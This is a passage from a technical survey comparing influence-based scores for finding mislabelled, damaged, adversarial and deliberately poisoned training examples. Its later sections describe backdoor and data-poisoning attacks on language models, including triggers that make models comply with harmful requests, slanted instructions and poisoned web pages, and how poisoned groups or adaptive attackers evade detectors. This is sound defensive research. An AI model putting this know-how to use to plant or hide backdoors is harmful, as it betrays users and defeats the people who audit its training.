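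Comparing the label's probability with that of the strongest other class also helps to separate wrong labels from unclear images. If a label has an average probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7 is spread evenly over seven classes, the label is still the model's best guess, but if the 0.7 all belongs to one class, the label is probably wrong. Training loss doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does PVI when the classes are equally common.

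Pickler and colleagues also found that held-out predictions did not consistently improve detection. For most methods other than confident learning, they recommend using predictions collected throughout training from a model that trained on the example. This weakens the case for using PVI to detect wrong labels, because averaging over the epochs of a single run deals with memorization with a fraction of the compute that PVI's held-out models need.

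### Errors in language data

Li and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on text. They fine-tuned three fairly small language models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, on news articles where 38% of the human labels were wrong. They also trained the first two on three standard language tasks with 40% uniform label noise. The loss after training had an average AUROC of only 0.56 over the nine settings, and self-influence was no better. On the news articles, DeBERTa's loss after training scored 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

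TracIn averaged 0.76 and the label-swap audit 0.72. TracIn scored about 0.84 on the news articles with all three models, but only about 0.69 on film-review sentences with uniform noise. Human errors were easier to find than random ones in this case. One likely reason is that the sentences have only two classes. With 40% of the labels flipped, wrong labels are nearly as common as right ones, so a detector has little evidence of which are wrong. With four classes of news, wrong labels can be spread over three alternatives.

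TracIn's lead over the loss is large here, but it doesn't establish that gradients are worth computing for language data, because TracIn again used earlier checkpoints and the loss did not. On images, the plain loss caught up once it came from an early checkpoint. It is still unknown whether it would do so on text, but anyone fine-tuning a language model could find out by saving the losses from the first epoch.

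### Detection figures without a loss baseline

Papers that propose new attribution methods often test how well the methods find wrong labels. They usually compare the new method with older attribution methods, which shows whether it is better than those but not whether any of them is worth using.

In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Their method gradually changes the training labels back from a neutral baseline and adds up each example's influence along the way. They compared it with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection and corrects for curvature.

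| Dataset | Influence functions | TracIn | TRAK | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.736 |

With only 100 wrong labels in each dataset, an AUROC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the order of the four methods on MNIST could easily be due to chance.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) used a larger dataset, 50,000 images from ImageNet with 10% of the labels changed. With a ResNet-18, TracIn had an AUROC of 0.54 and TRAK 0.60, not much better than guessing. With a vision transformer, TracIn reached 0.71 and TRAK 0.80. Learning how much weight to give each part of the network raised the scores to 0.61 and 0.68 for the ResNet and to about 0.84 for the transformer. Changing the network therefore made more difference than changing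 the attribution method.

Neither paper tests training loss as a detector. Its AUROC on the same networks would take minutes to compute, and without it readers can't tell whether 0.74 or 0.84 is better or worse than training loss would achieve. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence is better grounded in theory than the size of the loss, but they did not compare the two in their detection experiment either.

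### What leave-one-out adds to the loss

No published test shows conclusively whether F-SI and LSI find wrong labels better than other detectors, but linear regression suggests that the gain is probably small. In linear regression, F-SI is proportional to the leverage times the squared held-out error, and the leverage helps identify wrong labels only if label errors are more common among unusual inputs.

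If leverage is unrelated to whether a label is wrong, multiplying by it makes the ranking worse. Suppose the logarithm of the held-out squared error is normally distributed for both right and wrong labels, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a mean that is 2 higher for wrong labels. Ranking by held-out error then has an AUROC of 0.92. If the logarithm of the leverage is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of both the error and whether the label is wrong, ranking by the product has an AUROC of 0.84. The information-based score would then take more compute than held-out error and find fewer wrong labels.

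People may well mislabel unusual images more often than ordinary ones, in which case leverage would help. The scores might also be useful on datasets of only a few hundred examples, where withholding a fifth for cross-validation hurts.

The leave-one-out loss is easy to obtain when computing either F-SI or LSI. The linearized formula for F-SI predicts what a model trained without example i would output for any input, including xᵢ. LSI retrains a small probe without each example, and one more forward pass gives that probe's loss on the missing example. Harutyunyan and colleagues and Kaiser and colleagues could therefore have compared their scores with leave-one-out loss on the same models and changed labels with almost no extra computation, but neither group reported that comparison.

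## Damaged inputs and adversarial examples in the training set

An example can also be bad because its input is damaged or altered. A scanner may cut off half of an X-ray, a web crawler may save an error page in place of an article, or someone may alter an image on purpose. The label may still be right for what the input was supposed to show. Whether such an example gets an extreme score depends on how badly a model trained on the other examples predicts its label and on how unusual its input is. In linear regression these are the held-out error and the leverage, and damage to the input can raise either one without raising the other.

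### Adversarial images among cats and dogs

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested F-SI on adversarial examples as well as wrong labels. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which raises or lowers each pixel value by the same small amount ε, choosing the direction that would increase the network's loss. Because an image has so many pixels, changes too small to see can together change the predicted class.

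They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, then replaced 10% of the photographs with altered versions that this network misclassified. The alterations used ε = 0.01, which is about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then took a fresh pretrained ResNet-18 and computed F-SI for all 1,000 examples. The altered images had higher scores on average than the others.

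The likely reason is that the network processes an altered image of a cat as if it showed a dog, but the image keeps the label "cat", so it behaves like a mislabelled example. The second network had not been fine-tuned on the original images, but it presumably started from the same pretrained weights as the first, and F-SI uses the gradients at those weights. Changes that made one network misclassify an image would therefore tend to have the same effect on the other. Images altered to make an unrelated network misclassify them might not stand out as much.

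The authors write that F-SI can "successfully detect" adversarial examples, but their experiment does not support a claim that strong. They tried one weak attack on one dataset and, as in their test with wrong labels, report only a histogram. They also did not try images designed to fool the network while keeping F-SI low. This omission matters because *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that attackers can manipulate a related score.

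There may also be a selection effect. A small change most easily fools a network on images it was already unsure about, and these tend to have high F-SI anyway. If the researchers kept only the images on which the attack succeeded, some of the difference could have existed before the attack. Comparing the same 100 images before and after the attack would show whether it did, but the paper compares them only with the other 900.

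No one appears to have published a replication of this test or a test of F-SI against a stronger attack. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes a lack of studies on memorization and adversarial attacks, and the review *SoK* (2023) only assumes that adversarial training data have high self-influence.

### Adversarial inputs after training

There is more evidence on the related problem of recognizing adversarial inputs that reach a network after training. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, score an input by the trace of its Fisher information matrix. This trace equals the squared length of the loss gradient, averaged over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The score is close to the one-checkpoint form of self-influence but needs no label.

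Martin and Elster attacked a network trained on MNIST with a ten-step version of FGSM (ε = 0.1), which lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. The trace of the Fisher information matrix separated altered from original images with an AUROC of 0.94. The network still classified about half of the altered images correctly, so the trace was not just detecting wrong predictions. Martin and Elster cite an earlier outlier detection method, based on density estimation, that reached 0.906 against FGSM and 0.972 against an iterated attack, but the experiments differ too much to show which approach is better. They also caution that MNIST may be too simple for a serious test.

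*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) uses influence functions to find the training examples that most helped the prediction for each new input, then checks whether they are also the input's nearest neighbours in the network's features. The two sets correspond well for normal inputs but less for adversarial ones.

Neither result applies directly to cleaning a training set. A network that trains on an adversarial image can memorize it, and its gradient on that image then shrinks, as it does for a wrong label. *Memorization in deep learning* reports that networks memorize most adversarial examples during adversarial training because the examples are hard. Using a gradient score on training data would therefore require an early checkpoint or a model that has not trained on the image.

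Koh and Liang made a different kind of adversarial training image, using invisible changes intended to make the trained model misclassify a separate test image. The FGSM experiment did not test this kind, because its images were made to be misclassified themselves.

### Four influence signals on damaged data

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, made the broadest test of influence scores on damaged inputs. They used TracIn on the last layer throughout and compared four ways of turning its output into one number per training example:

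- self-influence;
- the sum of the example's influence on a clean validation set;
- the average size of that influence, ignoring its sign;
- the lowest total influence on any one class of the validation set.

The experiments, each repeated five times, used small subsets of three image datasets and three tabular ones, usually with 10% of the training examples altered.

Self-influence was the best of the four at finding uniform label noise. The plain sum was the worst, because an example that helps some validation examples and harms others can have a total near zero. Self-influence did worse when fewer labels were wrong, and much worse when the errors affected only one class, especially in networks trained from scratch.

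Part of this decline may come from the way they measured detection. They flagged exactly as many examples as were bad, so the F1 score they reported equals the share of flagged examples that were bad. This share falls when errors are rarer, even if the ranking is equally good. Suppose scores are normally distributed and mislabelled examples score two standard deviations higher on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. F1 is then about 0.77 if 30% of labels are wrong, 0.61 if 10% are wrong and 0.32 if 1% are wrong.

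The results for damaged inputs are more clearly negative. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues brightened some images or added stripes to them, without changing the labels. In another, they added images of one class from a different dataset, such as a type of clothing, to a set of digit images and gave them one of the digit labels. None of the four signals could find either kind of image.

ResNet-20 learned the foreign images' given labels with 100% accuracy, since similar garments with the same digit label form an easy pattern. Brightened or striped digits keep their correct labels, and a pretrained network can presumably still classify many of them correctly. The gradients are therefore unlikely to stay large for either kind of image. Similarly, strong pixel noise hardly changed the scores in the MNIST study of pointwise mutual information.

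In the tabular datasets, one class was made rare and no inputs were damaged. The paper calls these rare examples "near" anomalies and the foreign images "far" ones, though an appendix table swaps the names. Self-influence found the rare examples in the two-class dataset, but its F1 was close to zero in the other two, where guessing would give about 0.1. This is odd, because the network classified almost none of the rare examples correctly, and an example that a network keeps getting wrong should keep a large gradient. The paper does not explain the result. With gradients from the first epoch alone, however, self-influence found every rare example in one of these two datasets and had an F1 of about 0.6 in the other. When gradients from later epochs were added, it missed them again.

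### Whether damaged examples resemble one another

The *lorem ipsum* passages with random labels had only intermediate LSI, but when Kaiser and colleagues added random noise to the features of one class of chest X-rays, the LSI of that class rose, and more noise raised it further. They attribute both results to how similar the examples are, since the passages are much alike, whereas random noise makes every example different.

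Leverage shows how strong this effect can be. Take m copies of the same damaged input x, and let H₀ be the curvature from all the other examples. With q = xᵀH₀⁻¹x, which measures how unlike the other examples the input is, each copy has leverage

h = q/(1 + mq).

If q is 1, a single damaged input has a leverage of 0.5, ten copies have 0.09 each and 100 copies have 0.01 each. If the damage is instead random and pushes each of the 100 inputs in its own direction, each keeps a leverage of 0.5. This is why scattered damage scores so much higher than repeated damage. Only a limited number of inputs can keep a leverage of 0.5, because the leverages of all examples add up to at most the number of weights.

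In the X-ray experiment, every image in the class was noisy, so it could not test whether damaged images can be told apart from undamaged ones. Kaiser and colleagues also added the noise after the frozen network had computed its features, so the network could not filter any of it out, whereas it might filter out some noise in the pixels.

Similarity also explains why Myrtakis and colleagues could not find the groups of foreign images, which all came from one class, and corrupted images, which shared a few types of corruption. By contrast, the damaged inputs that people have found at the top of these rankings are mostly isolated cases. In the children's X-rays, Kaiser and colleagues found an adult woman's chest among the images with high LSI, along with cropped and badly exposed images. In a set of captioned photographs of bananas, a box of cucumbers scored high. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the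 ordinary MNIST images by self-influence and found a barely legible "2". These cases show that people can find stray inputs with the scores, but the cases come from looking at the highest scores, so they don't show how many stray inputs scored low.

In real datasets, the same damage often appears in many examples. A broken camera produces thousands of black frames, and a website may return the same placeholder for every missing picture. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) mentions tables that record missing values as −9999 and leaves how to value such data to future work. A single row with −9999 would have enormous leverage, but if thousands of rows have it, each one has very little. Counting repeated values and looking for duplicate images would find such damage more reliably than any leave-one-out score, and with very little computation.

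### Looking at the inputs directly

Outlier detectors ignore labels and measure only how much an input differs from the rest. Leverage is one such detector. In a regression with an intercept and n examples, it equals 1/n plus D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, a point's distance from the average adjusted for the spread of the data in each direction. Leverage can be computed from the features of a frozen network without training anything.

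F-SI multiplies leverage by the squared held-out error, and whether this helps detect damaged inputs depends on whether the damage also raises the error. Suppose damage raises the logarithm of the leverage by two standard deviations and leaves the error unchanged, as when a strange-looking image keeps a predictable label. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for wrong labels, leverage alone has an AUROC of 0.92 and the product has 0.84. If damage raises both by two standard deviations, the product reaches 0.98. F-SI should therefore do best on isolated inputs that are both unusual and wrongly or arbitrarily labelled, such as a photograph of a car in a set of radios. A plain outlier detector should do better on inputs that are merely damaged.

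No published benchmark compares the two directly on damaged training inputs, but some compare detectors that use the inputs with detectors that use a model. Jiang and colleagues tested eleven methods for valuing data, mainly on six tabular datasets. They added random noise to the inputs of 5% to 20% of 1,000 training examples, then split the examples into two groups by score. LAVA was usually the best method, although its results varied a good deal between datasets. It scores each example by how much that example adds to the distance between the whole training set and a clean reference set. Leave-one-out and influence functions were no better than random scores.

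F-SI would not necessarily fail too, because it measures even small changes in the model's outputs. Leave-one-out in this benchmark measures the change in accuracy on a validation set, and removing one example out of 1,000 will often not switch any validation prediction between right and wrong. The benchmark's influence estimate is also based on validation accuracy, so both methods measure an example's effect on accuracy and not how much the model learns from it. Data-OOB is the benchmark method most similar to PVI. It trains many models on random resamples of the data and checks whether those that did not see an example predict its label. It was the best method for noisy labels but only somewhat better than random for noisy inputs.

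In *LossVal*, Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) reran these tasks with a small neural network and added their own method, which learns a weight for each example during training. The table gives average F1 scores on the classification datasets. KNN-Shapley measures how much an example contributes to a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on clean data.

| Method | Noisy labels | Noisy inputs |
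|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 0.099 | 0.329 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.355 | 0.250 |
| LossVal, 30 epochs | 0.544 | 0.204 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| Leave-one-out (change in accuracy) | 0.173 | 0.150 |
| Flagging every example | 0.218 | 0.218 |

The last row gives the result of flagging the whole dataset, which follows from the noise rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and is not in the paper. For noisy inputs, only LAVA and KNN-Shapley beat this baseline, and LAVA not by much. For noisy labels, LAVA scored far below it, so a detector that finds bad inputs can be useless for finding bad labels.

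LossVal's loss function includes the distance between the training inputs and a clean set, which helps it find noisy inputs. When Wibiral and colleagues removed that term, F1 for noisy inputs fell from 0.204 to 0.153, while F1 for noisy labels stayed at about 0.54.

### Comparing each input with a clean set

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, use a simpler comparison with a clean set. For an input x, their score is

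(average similarity of x to the clean inputs) − (average similarity of x to the other training inputs),

where the similarity of two inputs is close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. Low scores are suspicious.

Repetition makes damage easier to find with this score but harder to find with F-SI or LSI. Suppose that 20% of a training set is damaged, that clean inputs have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, and that damaged inputs have a similarity of 0.1 to clean ones. A clean input scores 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.08. If the damaged inputs also have a similarity of 0.1 to one another, each scores 0. If they are all identical, each scores 0.1 − (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = −0.18, and the whole group drops to the bottom of the ranking.

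Zhu and colleagues damaged 20% of the inputs in two image and two text datasets by adding white noise to images and replacing words at random. Using 300 clean examples, their score picked out the damaged inputs better than LAVA, Data-OOB, KNN-Shapley and a fourth method on all four datasets. On AG News, a set of news articles, the other four methods did little better than chance. On film reviews, with 30 clean examples, 77% of the lowest-scoring fifth of inputs were damaged, compared with 20% for a random choice. LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to do as well. Zhu and colleagues were testing their own method, and they did not compare it with an ordinary outlier detector that needs no clean examples, so it is unclear how much of the method's success depends on having them.

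A wrong label on an ordinary image can't be detected from the input alone, so Zhu and colleagues add a second term based on how well a classifier trained on the clean set predicts the label. They combine the two terms into a single score, but anyone checking the data could look at them separately, because a low first term suggests a problem with the input, while a poor second term suggests a problem with the label.

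## Deliberate poisoning and attackers who know the score

An attacker can change how a model behaves by planting examples in its training data. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. A backdoor usually takes many poisoned examples with the same trigger, which lowers their leave-one-out scores.

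### How a group hides

In the ten-label example, wrong labels stood out less as they became more common, and the same holds for a dataset of any size. If m of n labels are wrong, removing a wrong one shifts the mean by (n − m)/(n(n − 1)) and removing a right one shifts it by m/(n(n − 1)). The ratio of squared scores is therefore ((n − m)/m)², which depends only on the share of wrong labels. An attacker who controls 1% of a large dataset would seem easy to catch, because the ratio would be 99², or 9,801.

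This works only if clean examples contradict the wrong labels. An attacker can avoid contradiction by giving the poisoned examples a feature that no clean example has. Take ridge regression with λ = 1, which minimizes the squared errors plus the squared weights. Suppose that k poisoned examples have a trigger feature equal to 1, while every clean example has 0 there. For simplicity, let the poisoned examples have the label 1 and zeros in all other features. The trigger's weight v then minimizes k(1 − v)² + v², which gives v = k/(k + 1). Without one of the poisoned examples it would be (k − 1)/k, so removing one changes the weight by

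k/(k + 1) − (k − 1)/k = 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Poisoned examples | Change from removing one | Sum of all the single changes | Change from removing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

When there are ten poisoned examples, the squared change for each is about 3,000 times smaller than for a single poisoned example on its own, although the backdoor is nearly twice as strong. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the ten hide one another equally well however many clean examples there are.

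F-SI is unaffected by this change, even for a single poisoned example, because it averages the change in predictions over clean validation inputs, where the trigger feature is 0 and its weight has no effect. Similarly, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because backdoors cause no errors on typical test examples. Validation inputs with the trigger would solve this, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. Researchers who plant the poison themselves have such inputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, evaluates each poisoned language model on both clean text and text with the same kind of poison.

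Held-out scores fail for a different reason. A model trained without one of the ten poisoned examples learns the trigger from the other nine, so its prediction for the missing example is only 0.1 away from the label. Five-fold cross-validation usually leaves seven or eight of those nine in the training set, so the error is hardly larger and PVI is high. TracIn is less affected. Ignoring weight decay, ten poisoned examples raise the trigger's weight ten times as fast as one does, so the sum of squared gradients for each is about a tenth of what it would be for a single poisoned example.

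Real poisoned examples also have ordinary content. A plane photograph that contains a trigger and is labelled "bird" may slightly change how the model classifies other planes, so its F-SI would not be exactly zero. But the better the trigger predicts the label, the less the other weights need to change.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

In the ridge example, the strength of the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Language models follow much the same pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size,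 even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. How fast it weakened varied with how the poison had been spread over the training batches, but the researchers had too few cases to say why.

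Poisoned documents that contain gibberish may be easier to detect than most others. Random text stays unpredictable however long a model trains, so its loss stays high. But a model can learn to predict a switch to fluent German, after which the loss no longer helps identify the document.

Pretraining is a realistic target because much of the training text comes from public web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on such pages has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which the paper describes as feasible. The planted text did not seem to affect the filtering pipeline's quality ratings for pages, so ordinary quality filters offer little protection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests poisoning rates below 0.1% in models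 with up to four billion parameters, and measures the backdoor again after each stage of post-training.

### Rescaled influence functions

Ordinary influence functions can underestimate the effect of even a single poisoned example, because they use the curvature of the loss with that example still included. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the curvature without it. In linear and logistic regression, this divides the ordinary estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. For linear regression, the result is the exact change from removing the example, so at a leverage of 0.9 the ordinary estimate is a tenth of the true change. Leverages this high are common when a model has about as many weights as training examples.

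To test this on poison, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label. They then trained a logistic regression on features from a frozen network and estimated how removing the added image would change the model's prediction for that same image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the actual change, while the rescaled version came much closer. Rubinstein and Hopkins conclude that poison of this kind can fool detection based on ordinary influence functions. However, they did not report how high the poisoned images ranked, so the test does not show how many of them a search would miss.

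Rescaling does not solve the problem of groups either. Both versions estimate a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members. For ten poisoned examples in the ridge regression, the ordinary sum is 0.083 and the rescaled sum is 0.091, but removing all ten changes the weight by 0.91. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their method is accurate when different examples barely interact, which is not true of examples with a common trigger. Their theorem applies only up to a certain number of removals, and for k such examples that limit is k/2, so it never covers removing the whole group. They say they do not expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

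### Tracing back from a suspicious prediction

A defender who has an input on which the attack works can look for the training examples that caused the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that even then, standard influence scores often pick out the wrong examples. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified all new zeros as airplanes, whereas networks trained without the 150 images divided new zeros almost evenly between the two classes, so the added images clearly determined the prediction. Yet neither influence functions nor TracIn consistently ranked any of them among the five most influential training images.

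The networks had learned the zeros so quickly that their losses were usually several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. Small losses mean small gradients, and all the scores were proportional to the length of the gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore rescale every gradient to length 1, which they call renormalization. Applied to TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

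GAS = η₁cos θ₁ + … + ηₜcos θₜ,

where θⱼ is the angle at checkpoint j between the gradient of a training example and the gradient of the suspicious prediction, and ηⱼ is the learning rate. In the ridge example, the poisoned examples and a triggered input containing nothing else have gradients in exactly the same direction, so the cosine is 1 however many there are. For clean examples it is 0. Comparing directions therefore removes the masking, provided that the defender has a triggered input.

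To find such inputs, Hammoudeh and Lowd compute GAS between every training example and each input the defender wants to check. Unlike an ordinary input, an attacked one has a small group of training examples with exceptionally high values. The method ranks inputs by how extreme this group is. It then removes the training examples above a cut-off for the top-ranked input and retrains, repeating both steps until the prediction for that input changes. The table shows the results of the removal step on four published attacks. The two poisoning attacks have no trigger and aim to change the prediction for a particular phrase or image.

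| Attack | Success before | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image poisoning | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The attack's success on the analysed input always fell to zero, because the procedure continues until the prediction changes. Success on other inputs with the same trigger is a better test, and it fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images. Test accuracy hardly changed.

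These figures assume that the defender has already picked out an attacked input. When the method had to find one among ordinary inputs, its ranking was nearly perfect for three of the attacks, and for image poisoning it ranked the attacked image first about three times in four. But the attacked input has to be among those checked, so for a backdoor, someone must already have used the trigger or the defender must have guessed it. The method is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to cleaning a dataset before training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) addresses the same task for programming assistants, tracing a reported bad completion back to the poisoned files.

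*f-INE* also works only if the target is known. Its test added 50 instructions with negatively slanted responses about Joe Biden, and another 50 about abortion, to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 clean instructions. After fine-tuning on the mixture, Llama-3.1-8B gave clearly more negative answers on both topics. To find the instructions responsible, the method takes ten test questions about a topic and, at 100 checkpoints, measures how similar their gradients are to those of training batches with and without a given instruction. The instruction's score measures how easily the two sets of similarities can be told apart.

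*f-INE* ranked over 60% of the slanted Biden instructions in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. One instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the response was only subtly negative. It scored 2.64 with *f-INE* but 0.04 with LESS, because its effect showed up at only a few checkpoints and nearly disappeared in LESS's average. Relying on rare checkpoints has a drawback, since *f-INE* worked less well with 60 or 80 checkpoints.

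Someone reading the top fifth of this dataset would check about 220 instructions to find a little over 30 of the 50 poisoned ones. The test shows that gradients can connect a planted bias to its source in an eight-billion-parameter model. But a defender who suspects that the model is biased about Biden could search the instructions for his name and probably find nearly all 50. The paper does not compare the gradient score with this search. A gradient score would be more useful if the poisoned instructions never mentioned the topic.

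### Finding groups in the network's features

Other defences don't need a trigger or a target, but they assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the trained network's features. For each label, Tran and colleagues find the direction in which the examples' features vary most. An example's outlier score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction. They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

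Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, and that the poisoned features lie a distance Δ from the clean ones on average. If the features otherwise have variance σ² in every direction, the variance along the line between the two groups is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

This direction stands out more as the poisoned share of the class grows, up to one half. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε. Separation is therefore guaranteed at a distance of about 8 standard deviations if 10% of the class is poisoned, 24 if 1% is and 77 if 0.1% is, though smaller distances can sometimes be enough.

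Leverage is computed from the same features but does not separate the poisoned group, because it divides each squared distance by the variance in that direction, which the poisoned examples have increased. With 64 normally distributed features and 10% poison, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 63 for clean examples and at most 72 for poisoned ones, no matter how far they are from the clean ones. The standard deviation is about 11, so the two groups would overlap heavily.

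On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 images per attack in a class of 5,000, each with a small coloured mark as the trigger. In most cases their method removed all but a few. The worst result they report left 57 of 250, but even then the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The method also discards a lot of clean data, because it removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every class. With 250 poisoned images in one of ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Test accuracy still stayed at about 92% to 93%, but removing this much clean data might do more harm in a dataset with many rare examples.

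*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) divides each class into two clusters. The method takes the features from the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions and applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. With 10% poison in MNIST, it separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. With at least 10% poison, it made no mistakes on road signs with a planted note or on film reviews with a planted signature.

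Since k-means always produces two clusters, the defender must still decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. Clean examples mostly get the same labels as before, while poisoned ones mostly get a different label, usually the class they came from. For each cluster, they divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. Over ten classes, this ratio was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones. The test is a leave-one-out comparison for a whole group, so other poisoned examples in the group can't mask the effect of removing one.

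All of this depends on the clusters being correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose features resembled those of the class they were planted in. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have found about 17 of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports poor separation on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did remove single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so separation may also depend on the network, the layer and the exact trigger.

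Low poisoning rates are also a problem. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tested on code models succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. If 0.00016% of a dataset is poisoned, as in Souly and colleagues' largest models, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a distance of nearly 2,000 standard deviations. A defender would first need to narrow the search to a much smaller part of the pretraining corpus.

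*GradSentry* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example, without clustering, by the entropy of the singular values of its gradient. This entropy is low if a few directions dominate the gradient and high if many contribute equally. Poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, and the method worked at different poisoning rates and with little data. Because it does not compare examples with one another, poisoned examples cannot escape detection merely by being similar. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and the link between poisoning and higher entropy is only empirical, so an attacker might find poisoned examples that don't raise the entropy.

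### When the attacker knows the detector

Once a detector is public, an attacker can design poison that it scores as ordinary. Do and colleagues' attack on memorization scores shows that informativeness scores are vulnerable too. But the poison must still change the model's behaviour, so a detector is hardest to evade if it measures something the attack needs. Detectors that measure influence on the target are therefore harder to evade than those that measure training loss, since poison can easily work without a high loss.

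Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by optimising the image poisoning attack to keep GAS low as well. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisoned images and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the attacked image. The attack also succeeded less often, partly because the extra computation left memory for fewer poisoned images. Cleaning still corrected the targeted prediction, but for three of the four pairs of classes it removed only 18% to 36% of the poison, so a corrected prediction does not prove that the dataset is clean. The results are encouraging, but the test is limited because the same people designed the defence and the attack.

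They expect their method to fail when the attack needs very few examples, when the attack's examples make up a large share of the data (say, 10%), or when those examples influence the target no more than clean ones do. An attacker might also try to make the defence remove good data. They suggest limiting how much the method may remove before a person has to investigate.

Defenders can respond by scoring groups instead of single examples. Choosing the groups is difficult, since 1,000 examples contain about 10²³ different groups of ten. Defenders can find candidates by clustering the examples or by using records of where the data came from, for instance to leave out everything from one website or contributor at a time. Even with groups, F-SI is not suitable for backdoors. In the ridge example, removing all ten poisoned examples still changes no prediction on a clean input, so the defender has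 to test the new model on the removed examples, as Chen and colleagues do.

Keeping the scoring model secret, or using several, also makes evasion harder. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't control the training has to make the poisoned features look normal for any architecture and settings the defender might choose. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that the attacker doesn't know the random seed, so the poison has to work on average over many possible training runs. Secrecy is less useful if poison made for one network also looks normal to others, as it may when they all start from the same pretrained weights.

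Varying the training data attacks the masking directly. Suppose that each scoring model trains on a random share s of the data. In the ridge regression with k poisoned examples, the average error on a poisoned example that the model did not see is

(1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)/(ks).

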